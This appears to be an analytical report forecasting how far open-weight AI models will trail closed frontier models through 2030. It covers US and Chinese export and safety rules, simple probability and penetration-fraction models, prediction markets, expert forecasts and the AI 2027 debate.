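In September, Congress advanced a bill to support American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill would promote the use of these models and require regular public warnings about models from foreign adversaries, according to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial opposing the bill in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

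Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were also negotiating a draft bill that would let the federal government block models it considers unsafe. That power could stop an American lab from publishing weights, but not a lab in another country.

Lambert similarly argues that if the United States bans open models above some level of computing power, another country will train and publish them, and Americans will get them anyway with less oversight. His argument depends on at least one capable country continuing to allow publication. For now that country is China, which has begun to write its own rules.

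### China's draft export controls

In early July 2026, Chinese officials discussed limits on overseas access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, and called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Some observers took his remark about open source as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing wants both open source and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

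On 16 October, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology followed with draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Developers would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model met any of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026, according to ChinaTalk |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None released; the largest took about 2 × 10^25 |
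| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Among the world's top ten | Depends on which ranking the authorities use |

The top-ten rule is the broadest. The ranking can be based on overall performance, a special skill, usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not specify who compiles it. Any Chinese model strong enough to lead among open-weight models would probably be in the top ten on at least one of these measures.

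The draft also has large exceptions. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that AI technology already in the public domain is exempt, and that developers may get an "automatic authorization" for open-source releases. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or a paid connection, but running it on servers abroad would require a licence. Without automatic authorisation, the rules would favour closed services over open weights. ChinaTalk points out that labs have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

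One part, in force since 16 October, requires exporters to register the listed technologies with the commerce ministry before exporting them. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) includes licensing model weights for use abroad among the activities that require registration. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week, according to a social media account linked to state television and cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the rule has not stopped the leading releases.

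The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is not shutting off open models now but is making clear that it can.

The draft may already affect what developers put into their models. It would prohibit the export of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights. If such cuts continue, open models could fall further behind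 in hacking while keeping pace in other fields. How long a cut lasts depends on how the developer made it, because users need more data and computing power to teach a model a skill it never learned than to train away a refusal.

### The chance that at least one lab keeps publishing

A simple model shows why the number of open labs can be misleading. Suppose that N labs can come close to the frontier, and each of them still publishes its best model in 2030 with probability q. If the labs decide independently, the chance that all of them stop is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one continues is therefore

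P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

With six labs and q = 0.5, the chance that all six stop is 1 in 64, so P is 98 percent. If each lab has only a 20 percent chance of staying open, P is still 74 percent. All the probabilities in this model are illustrations, not estimates.

The lag depends on the strongest lab that still publishes. If the six labs are spaced a month apart and q is 0.5, the strongest lab still publishing is on average about 0.9 months behind the best of the six, provided at least one still publishes. Under these assumptions, several labs could close their models without much effect on the open-weight share.

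But the labs do not decide independently. Most of the strongest ones are in China, where one ministry could stop them all from releasing weights. They are also subject to the same chip rules and share many investors, and Baidu's change of course shows that one lab's decision can influence another's.

Now add a shared cause, such as a national rule against publishing, that has a chance c of arriving each year and then stops every lab in the country for good. Over T years,

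P = (1 − c)^T × [1 − (1 − q)^N]

If c is 10 percent, the chance that the rule has not arrived after four years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66 percent. That is the most P can be, however many labs there are.

| Yearly chance of a shared stop | At least one of 6 labs still open after four years | At least one of 12 labs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | over 99% |
| 5% | 80% | 81% |
| 10% | 65% | 66% |
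| 20% | 40% | 41% |

Adding a lab in another country raises P far more than adding labs in the same one. With c at 10 percent, six more labs under the same government raise P by about one percentage point, while a single lab elsewhere with a 50 percent chance of staying open raises it from 65 to 82 percent. Mistral, Amazon and Thinking Machines could each fill this role, though the lag would probably be longer if one of them became the leading open developer. An outside lab would help less if the shared cause affected several countries. A severe attack using an open model, or an agreement between the United States and China, could lead several governments to act at the same time.

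Assuming the rule is permanent makes the result too pessimistic. If a government that had imposed the rule had a 30 percent chance of lifting it each year, the probability of being free of the rule after four years would rise from 66 to 78 percent. The assumption that a rule stops all releases may also be wrong, since the Chinese draft would require a licence but might grant it automatically for open-source releases.

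### Closed models that the public cannot use

The best model in existence may be stronger than the public frontier, because closed developers also decide what to release and to whom. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. Google let cyber defenders try Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026, before its general release on 10 November.

Anthropic handled its November models differently. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but only organisations that pass a verification programme can use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A test that triggers Fable 5.2's safeguards would therefore underestimate the capability of the closed frontier in the fields where misuse is most serious.

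Governments have also restricted closed models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The Commerce Department had revoked its order on Anthropic's models by early July 2026, according to a trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen. In August, five Democratic senators warned that such sudden restrictions give customers a reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models.

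The penetration formula can include withheld models. If the best of them is M months ahead of the public frontier, the fraction becomes

p = 2^(−(L + M)/D)

If the lag L and the doubling time D are both four months, the fraction is 50 percent when the best closed model is available to the public. It falls to 35 percent if the best closed model is two months ahead of anything the public can use (M = 2), and to 18 percent if it is six months ahead. Outsiders rarely know M, and it can change without notice. If closed developers held back their models for longer, the public frontier would slow down and open models would appear to catch up, even if they were no closer to the strongest models inside the labs.

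## Projecting the gap to 2030

To project the open-weight share, a forecaster chooses a measure, fits it to past data, chooses a rule for extending the fit, and allows for the chance that developers stop publishing weights. Each choice is uncertain, so the result should be a range. The illustrative calculations below project to the end of 2030, about four years after the latest measurements. Their inputs are published, but the projections themselves are not published forecasts.

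### Choosing a measure and fitting the past

This projection measures the gap as a lag in months, because the measure has to be usable in 2030 as well as now. A lag in months can be carried over from one set of tests to the next, and the penetration fraction can be calculated from the lag and the frontier's doubling time. Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of tests meets this requirement. Percentages, such as the 3 percent performance gap that Mozilla announced in July 2026, don't meet it either.

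A trend fitted to past lags can easily mislead. In mid-2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't trust it, so he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks from the same firm. Their average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. Much of the improvement had come from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most other benchmarks it had grown moderately.

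On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index. The linear trend was unlikely to continue, because a coding lag of one or two months cannot shrink by another 13 months.

The projection also depends on which model is used as the end point. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. A line through these two points reaches zero in September 2026. If the line instead ends at GLM-5.2, released two months after V4 Pro with a lag of 3.4 months, it reaches zero in about March 2027.

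### A constant lag

The simplest projection assumes that the lag stays constant. Epoch AI described the record up to April 2026 as a "constant-ish lag" and tentatively attributed it to a compute gap that had also changed little. The lag on its index averaged about three months up to October 2025, and Epoch AI put it at four months for early 2026. If it stays at four months, the best open-weight models of December 2030 will match the best closed models of August 2030.

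The table gives the penetration fraction for several constant lags, using the formula p = 2^(−L/D). A doubling time of four months is close to recent estimates for the frontier, and seven months is close to the pace before 2024. The fractions in the table are illustrations, not published estimates.

| Lag in 2030 | Fraction if the frontier doubles every 4 months | Fraction if it doubles every 7 months |
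|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 82% |
| 4 months | 50% | 67% |
| 8 months | 25% | 45% |
| 14 months | 9% | 25% |
| 24 months | 2% | 9% |

The doubling time matters more when the lag is long. The slower frontier raises the fraction by about a sixth when the lag is two months, but almost sixfold when the lag is 24 months.

Open-weight models with 50 percent of closed models' task horizon in 2030 could also handle much longer tasks than today's models. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours around September 2026. If a 10-hour horizon doubled every four months until the end of 2030, it would reach about 82,000 hours, or 41 years of full-time work. An open-weight model with half that horizon could do projects that take a person 20 years. With a seven-month doubling time, closed models' horizon would be about 1,700 hours, or ten months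 of work. The assumed doubling time therefore affects what open models can do in 2030 far more than it affects their share.

### Two separate growth rates

A forecaster can fit separate trends to open and closed models instead of assuming that both improve equally fast. Mozilla did this with METR's time horizons and found that open models were 4.4 months behind, but that their horizon doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months.

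The calculation has three steps. A lag of 4.4 months, at the closed models' pace, is a gap of

4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 doublings

Each month, open models gain

1/3.9 − 1/5.5 = 0.075 doublings

on closed ones. They would therefore close the gap in

0.8 / 0.075 = 10.7 months

Mozilla's data end on 1 September 2026, so the two lines would cross in July 2027. By the end of 2030, the best open model would have more than eight times the horizon of the best closed one. This can't be right, because closed developers can download open models and build on them, so the rule must fail by the time the lines cross.

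Small errors in the growth rates change the projected date a great deal. If the true doubling times were 4.4 and 5 months instead of 3.9 and 5.5, the wait would triple to 32 months. The wait also depends on how the 4.4-month lag is defined. The calculation above assumes that open models are where closed models were 4.4 months ago. If open models will instead need another 4.4 months to reach today's closed level, the gap is 1.1 doublings and the wait is 15 months.

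The growth rate of closed models is in dispute. METR (2026) estimates that the frontier's horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about every 2.9 months, which is nearly twice as fast as Mozilla's figure for closed models. Its estimate from the previous set of tasks was 109 days. Testing the same models on the newer tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper.

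With METR's doubling time of 89 days for closed models and Mozilla's of 3.9 months for open ones, the gap widens. Starting from the same 4.4-month lag, open models would fall to under 2 percent of the closed models' level by the end of 2030. Depending on which published growth rate is used, open models would therefore be either far ahead in 2030 or very far behind.

The open trend is probably the less reliable of the two, because METR's data include so few recent open-weight models. Open developers also started late, and part of their fast growth may come from catching up, which they can do only once.

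### Jumps and catch-up

Mozilla's chart is captioned "the gap resets every release cycle". Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis describe catch-up cycles that are resets of this kind. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning models (beginning with o1-preview in September 2024), and agents (beginning with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025).

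Each era uses new benchmarks, with the best model's score set to 100. In the first era, Llama 2 was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the second, DeepSeek-R1 was 12.1 points behind o1, and an updated R1 caught up after 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 caught up after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 after six.

The reported halving of the catch-up time with each era cannot continue until 2030. The last two eras began 14 months apart, and at that interval four more would begin by the end of 2030. Four more halvings would cut the catch-up time from 4.8 months to nine days, but a new training run takes perhaps three months.

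It is also unclear whether the catch-up time has halved. By the 17-benchmark count, the original R1, not the updated one, matched o1-preview at several levels after 4.3 months. If that counts as catching up, the catch-up time rose slightly in the agent era. The lag grew more when measured in closed releases. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a leading model every 51 days in the agent era, whereas the average interval in the reasoning era was 120 days. Open models therefore took about two closed releases to catch up in the reasoning era and about three in the agent era.

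Matching the first model of an era is easier than matching the current frontier. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

Even if the halving is wrong, the idea of cycles is useful because it explains why forecasts made a few weeks apart can point in opposite directions. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public, 12 points behind the best closed model. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported in November that the gap had narrowed again, after Moonshot published the weights and the model beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 18 points, with 65 to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models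 may fall behind*.

A cyclical forecast for 2030 depends on where in the cycle the date falls. If a new era begins every 14 months and open developers need five months to match its first model, they would be behind that model 36 percent of the time. At this pace, an era would begin in July 2030 and open models would match its first model in December, so a delay of a few months could change the result for the end of the year. Forecasting the average over 2030 is therefore better than forecasting the position on one day.

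### A lag that follows compute

The remaining rule calculates the lag from the compute gap between the leading closed lab and the best lab that publishes weights. The table assumes that training methods become ten times as efficient each year, which is Ho's best guess, and that compute for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. The fractions use a four-month doubling time.

| Compute gap in 2030 | Lag | Penetration fraction |
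|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.4 months | 56% |
| 10 times | 7.1 months | 29% |
| 100 times | 14.1 months | 9% |

The gap in compute is now roughly tenfold. It would widen to a hundredfold in four years if the leaders' compute grew fivefold a year and open developers' compute grew 2.8-fold. It could narrow to threefold if one of the richest labs published its best model, or if Chinese developers obtained many more chips.

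Chinese chips are weaker than Nvidia's, which makes a wider gap plausible. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, a twenty-fifth of the 50 quadrillion that Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform. The Huawei chip also has half the memory. China can partly make up for the lower speed by building more chips.

The formula ignores distillation, which probably makes today's lag shorter than it would be from compute alone. Starting from the measured lag allows for this. Whatever the lag is now, it doubles if the compute gap widens from tenfold to a hundredfold, and roughly halves if the gap narrows to threefold. If today's lag is four months, compute gaps of 3, 10 and 100 give lags of about 2, 4 and 8 months, and fractions of 71, 50 and 25 percent. This method assumes that distillation will help as much in 2030 as it does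 now.

The compute rule is the most useful of the four for forecasting 2030 because it gives a reason for the lag to change. A constant lag is a reasonable default for the next year or two. The two growth rates are little help in forecasting 2030, and the cycles are better for judging how much the lag will swing than for predicting its average.

### If releases stop

All four rules apply only if someone keeps publishing weights. Suppose the last release near the frontier comes at the end of 2028, when the lag is four months. The lag then grows by a month every month and reaches 28 months by the end of 2030. The fraction falls from 50 percent to less than 1 percent with a four-month doubling time, and from 67 percent to 6 percent with a seven-month doubling time.

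A halt in China alone would do less damage, since American labs could go on publishing models about three months further behind.

In the previous section's release model, a 10 percent yearly chance of a shared stop left a 65 percent chance that at least one of six labs would still be publishing after four years. The two outcomes are 50 percent if releases continue and 1 percent if they stop at the end of 2028. Their probability-weighted average, 33 percent, would mislead anyone who planned for it, because neither outcome is close to that figure.

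For lags of four to eight months and doubling times of four to seven months, the fraction in 2030 is between 25 and 67 percent if releases continue. If releases stopped at the end of 2028, it would be between 0.4 and 6 percent, and a later stop would leave a higher fraction.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The starting point is a lag of four months, a doubling time of four months, continued releases and a frontier that includes only models the public can use. These assumptions give an open-weight share of 50 percent.

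| Assumption | Cases compared | Fraction in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | 14 months or 2 months | 9% or 71% | 62 points |
| Continued release | Last release at the end of 2028, or no stop | 1% or 50% | 49 points |
| Which frontier counts | Best unreleased model 7.2 months ahead, or public models only | 14% or 50% | 36 points |
| Doubling time | 89 days or 7 months | 39% or 67% | 28 points |
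| Benchmark type | Private tests (9 months) or public tests (5 months) | 21% or 42% | 21 points |

The lag ranks first because its range is so wide. Two months is near the bottom of Raschka's release-day lags, and the compute rule gives 14 months for a hundredfold gap. A forecaster who expected the lag to stay between two and eight months would get a difference of 46 points and rank continued release first.

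The figure for unreleased models comes from GPT-4, which finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also consider a more recent model, Claude Mythos. If it finished training in mid-February 2026, it existed for 114 days before the public could use Fable 5. A lead of that length would give a fraction of 26 percent. These delays are only a rough guide, since the best unreleased model may be further ahead just after training ends than on average.

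The doubling time ranks low partly because the starting lag is short. If the lag were 14 months, lengthening the doubling time from 89 days to seven months would raise the fraction about sixfold, from 4 to 25 percent.

The type of benchmark comes last, but it may matter more than the table suggests. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026, basing 60 percent of the score on tests with private questions or withheld answers, the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis also replaced several tests, so question privacy may not explain all of the change. The new index gives 15 percent of its weight to a private coding test that measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's work, and another 15 percent to scientific research tasks.

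The lag also varies by field. A forecast for hacking should use the longer lag that Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rather than the four-month lag from a general index. A lag of six and a half months gives a fraction of 32 percent.

### Assumptions that move together

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter, but several are likely to change at once. The American limits on chip rental have reportedly led Z.ai to delay its releases. Tom's Hardware considers these limits together with the new defences against distillation, and estimates that the lag could grow from between three and six months to as much as nine, though it does not explain how it reached this figure. With a nine-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the fraction would be 21 percent.

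Both pressures affect the same labs, and each makes the other worse. A lab that loses access to closed models' answers needs more of its own compute to replace them, while chips are harder to get. It also has less money to spare, which gives it more reason to keep its best model closed. A forecast that treated the lag and the chance of continued release as independent would underestimate how often a long lag coincides with labs ending open releases.

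Closed developers could keep their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers, which would put the private frontier further ahead of the public one. Epoch AI points out that this would also make distillation harder, so open models might fall further behind the public frontier as well. Suppose the best private model is four months ahead of the best public one, and the loss of distillation increases open models' lag behind the public frontier from four months to six. The open-weight fraction, measured against the private frontier, would be 18 percent, compared with 25 percent if the lag had stayed at four months.

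The link between the lag and the doubling time can widen or narrow the range, for example, when the lag is either four or eight months and the doubling time is either four or seven months.

- If AI speeds up research mainly inside the richest labs, the frontier grows faster and open developers fall further behind. A short doubling time then goes with a long lag, and the fraction is either 25 or 67 percent.
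- If a shortage of chips or money slows everyone down, the frontier grows more slowly and open developers take longer to catch up. A long doubling time then goes with a long lag, and the fraction is either 45 or 50 percent.

Both cases use the same four inputs. A forecaster who picks the lag and the doubling time separately will mix the two cases, so it is better to choose a case first and then pick values that fit it.

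### If the frontier slows down

Nobody knows whether the frontier can keep doubling every few months until 2030. Whether a slowdown would help open models catch up depends on its cause.

Suppose training compute stops growing for everyone, perhaps for lack of electricity or money, while methods still become ten times as efficient each year. The effective computing power of the largest training runs, which had grown 50-fold a year from compute and methods together, then grows only tenfold a year. If the time horizon depends on this effective computing power alone, its doubling time rises from 4 months to 6.8. But open developers slow down as well, and with a tenfold compute gap their lag rises from 7.1 months to 12, so the fraction stays at 29 percent.

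The first table shows the same pattern. A lag of 14 months with a four-month doubling time gives 9 percent, and so does a lag of 24 months with a seven-month doubling time, because in both cases open models are about three and a half doublings behind. But the longer lag gives anyone preparing for a dangerous capability ten more months.

The fraction can rise if only the frontier slows down, for example because the leaders have used up the gains from current methods. Open developers can still use methods that others have shown to work. If their lag stays at 4 months while the frontier's doubling time rises from 4 months to 12, the fraction rises from 50 to 79 percent.

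If the frontier stopped advancing and open developers kept their former pace, they would close a four-month lag in four months and a 14-month lag in 14. They might take longer, because investors could lose interest and distilled models may still be weaker on unfamiliar tasks. But if the frontier stopped by 2028, even a slow catch-up would probably bring the open-weight share close to 100 percent by the end of 2030, provided someone still published weights.

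If only public releases slowed down, the fraction would depend on whether it was measured against the public or the private frontier. If open-weight models were two months behind the public frontier, and the public frontier were ten months behind the private one, the fraction would be 71 percent against the public frontier and 12.5 percent against the private one.

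## What forecasters have predicted, and how it turned out

Few published forecasts of the open-weight lag are precise enough to check later. The two prediction markets that run to 2030 have five and 16 traders. Both point to a lag of more than a year, although evaluators measured lags of two to ten months in 2026.

### Two markets on the lag in 2030

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers to answer about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030, including how far open models would be behind closed ones. Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, hosts copies of this question for both years. The organiser settles it by counting the months between the release of the best open-weight model at the time and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. The comparison uses average scores on a diverse range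 of benchmarks, which the rules don't name.

Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* showed an expected lag of 21.6 months for 2030 in April 2026, up from 14 months in September 2025. The table gives the chance that the lag will be longer than each period, for both this market and Manifold's market for 2027.

| Lag longer than | 2027 market, May 2026 (2 traders) | 2030 market, September 2025 (4 traders) | 2030 market, April 2026 (5 traders) |
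|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 82% | 71% | 85% |
| 2 months | 72% | 67% | 81% |
| 6 months | 50% | 65% | 76% |
| 12 months | 26% | 56% | 70% |
| 24 months | 6% | 19% | 62% |
| 48 months | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Expected lag | 9.3 months | 14 months | 21.6 months |

Between September and April, the 2030 market gained one trader, and its probability of a lag above two years rose from 19 to 62 percent. A single bet can move the price that far in a market this small. Measurements from the time don't explain the change, since Epoch AI estimated a four-month lag for early 2026. With a four-month doubling time, the penetration fraction for 2030 would be 9 percent using the September figure and 2 percent using the April one.

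The expected lag of 21.6 months is also a poor summary of the bets, because it falls in the 12-to-24-month range, which had only an 8 percent chance in April. A lag of two to four years had a 56 percent chance, and no lag had 15 percent.

Traders may have expected long lags because of the background text, which gives a lag of about 24 months ever since GPT-2, with GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B as the latest example. Meta released that Llama model 16 months after GPT-4's public release, which is the starting point under the rules. The lag is nearly 24 months only if counted from when OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

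The rules resemble Raschka's release-day count, which gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a lag of 64 days in November 2026. That lag would have to grow tenfold to reach 21.6 months. The rules also don't account for a halt in releases. If the last strong open model came out in 2028, four months after its closed equivalent, the official answer in 2030 would still be four months, even though the frontier had advanced for two more years.

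One commenter on the 2027 market objected that a lag above 24 months was almost impossible, because DeepSeek-R1 had already come close to o1, which he dated to December 2024. His case is stronger now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched a closed model from September 2026 on Raschka's index. Even an open model released on the last day of 2027 could be at most 16 months behind, so the 6 percent chance of a lag above 24 months should now be close to zero.

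The other market, Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*, stood at 75 percent in April 2026. Its premise comes from a discussion of the *AI 2027* scenario on the blog Astral Codex Ten. One commenter called the question unfalsifiable and disputed the word "remain", because by his count the gap had not exceeded eight months since mid-2023. Another trader read "one year" as a rough indication that open and closed developers were not swapping the lead every other month. The 75 percent may therefore partly reflect guesses about how the market's creator will interpret the question.

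Larger groups can be overconfident too. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) examined his readers' 90 percent confidence ranges. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half could contain the correct answer. He found the same overconfidence across all the questions.

### A 13 percent chance of leading in 2027

FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) gives a 13 percent chance that an open-weight model will lead a major combined leaderboard on at least 91 days in 2027, or a quarter of the year. The days need not be consecutive, and a day tied for first place counts as half a day.

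An AI system probably made this forecast. The page shows a written answer to a typed question, offers credit for running more questions and names no human forecaster, but FutureSearch does not explicitly say who or what wrote the answer. Either way, the forecast is a single opinion rather than a panel average.

FutureSearch puts the chance that an open model briefly reaches first place at 35 to 45 percent. An overall probability of 13 percent therefore implies that a model that gets there has roughly a one-in-three chance of accumulating 91 days there. This seems reasonable, since the median lead at the top lasts about seven weeks and an open model would need almost two such leads.

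The forecast's starting point went out of date within weeks. When FutureSearch made the forecast, the best open model, GLM-5.2, was nine points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 then scored 57 in July, three points behind. By late November, on the rebuilt index, the gap was 18 points. The forecast also depends on the choice of leaderboard. FutureSearch mainly uses Artificial Analysis and checks it against LMArena, where people vote between two anonymous answers and the best clearly open model was about 27th. The chance would be higher if leading any major leaderboard were enough.

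### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest regular survey of this kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from companies, universities and policy organisations. The panel's third survey included a question called "Open vs Proprietary Polarity". Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes one of the panel's example questions, about the benchmark scores of open-source and proprietary models in 2025, 2027 and 2030. The panel's summary does not include the answers among its main findings.

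The panel's method would suit a forecast of the lag. On questions with a numerical answer, each expert usually gives a middle estimate and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues can then separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement among experts, neither of which is visible in a single average like the one on Manifold. Across the first three surveys, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the variation.

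Individual experts have mostly predicted that little will change. In February 2026, Lambert wrote that the likeliest future "by far" was a lag of six to nine months, which corresponds to a penetration fraction of 21 to 35 percent if the doubling time is four months. He gave no probability, end date or index, so whether he has been right so far depends on whose measurements are used. CAISI put the lag at eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six months for GLM-5.2, both within his range, but Raschka put it at 64 to 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is below it.

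Lambert also wrote that open models had stayed closer than he and many other experts would have expected, given the leading American labs' much greater resources. He thinks open models could still take the lead, but only through a fundamental innovation, such as a way to cut training costs a hundredfold or to merge and share parts of models that different labs have trained.

In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much in two to three years, a period that ends between April 2028 and April 2029. The forecast would be correct if the gap stayed the same or grew enormously. It also compares countries rather than open and closed models, so if an American lab published the weights of its best model, the open-weight lag could vanish while the gap between the United States and China stayed the same.

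State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* predicts that a major lab will return to publishing the weights of frontier models to win over the US administration. To count fully, the model must be at or near the frontier, and the lab must present the release as a matter of American competitiveness or national strategy. OpenAI's gpt-oss doesn't count, because it came out before the prediction and was a tier below the frontier. Meta's Muse Glimmer of August 2026 would have to meet both conditions.

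### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes in detail how AI might become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. A 2025 forum post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, objects that the scenario mentions open source only once, in passing, and gives no reason for open models to disappear.

The objection is based on the scenario's own dates. In February 2028, a closed model in the scenario can plan how to create an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models are a year behind, anyone could download that ability in February 2029. Slowing frontier development might add to the danger, because the world would wait longer for AI systems strong enough to defend it.

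Kokotajlo replied in the comments that a minor lab might publish the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028, though this was not guaranteed. He thought superintelligent systems would by then be watching for terrorists and could limit the damage from an attack. He also doubted that there were many groups that wanted to build such weapons and lacked only the knowledge, and said he would worry much more if someone showed him ten such groups. He was not confident in his answer, and said his team had thought only a little about open models and had very limited space.

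Both sides accept a lag of about a year for the sake of argument, but disagree about how much it matters. For example, a 12-month lag gives a penetration fraction of 12.5 percent if the frontier doubles every four months, but 0.02 percent if it doubles every month, as it might when AI systems do most AI research. In the second case, open models would hardly matter in a competition with the frontier. A year-old weapon design could still do harm, though, if defences don't improve as fast as the frontier does. In his reply, Kokotajlo assumes that they will.

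Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier essay *Situational Awareness*, which the forum post quotes, predicted "far more divergence" between the closed frontier and open models within a couple of years, because the leading labs had stopped publishing their methods. More than two years later, this has not happened on any general measure. The lag on the 17-benchmark count has grown since January 2025, but only to between four and ten months. His reasoning could still prove right if research by AI systems gives the leading labs methods that others cannot copy.

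### A scenario built on memory prices

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the most detailed economic scenario. It starts from a shortage of computer memory, which has become a large part of the cost of AI chips. In this scenario, a frontier training run costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion if the shortage lasts, while the cost of reproducing the previous frontier's capabilities falls towards $5 million.

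| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run, 2026 | $1.5 billion | Assumed starting point |
| Growth in training compute | 2.5 times a year | Assumed |
| Fall in hardware cost per operation | 25% a year, or 10% in a shortage | Assumed |
| Frontier training run, 2030 | $18 billion or $38 billion | Calculated from the values above |
| Reproducing the previous frontier, 2030 | About $5 million | Projected, with reasons but no measured rate |
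| Ratio of the two costs, 2030 | 3,600 to 7,400 | Calculated |

The frontier figure can be checked in one line. Compute grows 2.5-fold in each of four years, and each operation becomes 25 percent cheaper each year:

$1.5 billion × 2.5⁴ × 0.75⁴ = $18.5 billion

With 10 percent in place of 25, the result is $38 billion. The calculation multiplies by the growth rate four times, so small changes in that rate greatly change the result. At threefold growth the ordinary case also reaches $38 billion, and at twofold growth it falls to under $8 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts recent growth at about fivefold, which would give almost $300 billion. The range of $18 to $38 billion therefore reflects two hardware assumptions and does not cover all the uncertainty. Matsuoka describes the model as a tool for trying out different inputs and warns against false precision.

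The $5 million covers only distillation and reinforcement learning on top of an existing open model, which someone else has already paid to train. If developers stopped publishing strong base models, this approach would produce only improved versions of old ones. A cost ratio in the thousands therefore doesn't show how many months open models would be behind, and Matsuoka's scenario includes no figure for the lag.

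Matsuoka also assumes that open models have effectively caught up for most everyday work, with GLM-5.2 as the main example. In CAISI's tests, that model was about six months behind, but the assumption may still hold for routine tasks.

He compares the cost of running models by the cost of moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data from memory, because generating text depends mainly on how fast a chip can do this. In 2026, a company that buys new chips pays about 17 cents, while one whose older chips have already paid for themselves pays about 5 cents. He puts the newcomer's cost at 3.2 times the established company's in 2026, 1.9 times in 2027 and three to four times by the end of the decade. If this is right, free weights would not open the hosting business to everyone, because established data centre owners could always undercut new ones.

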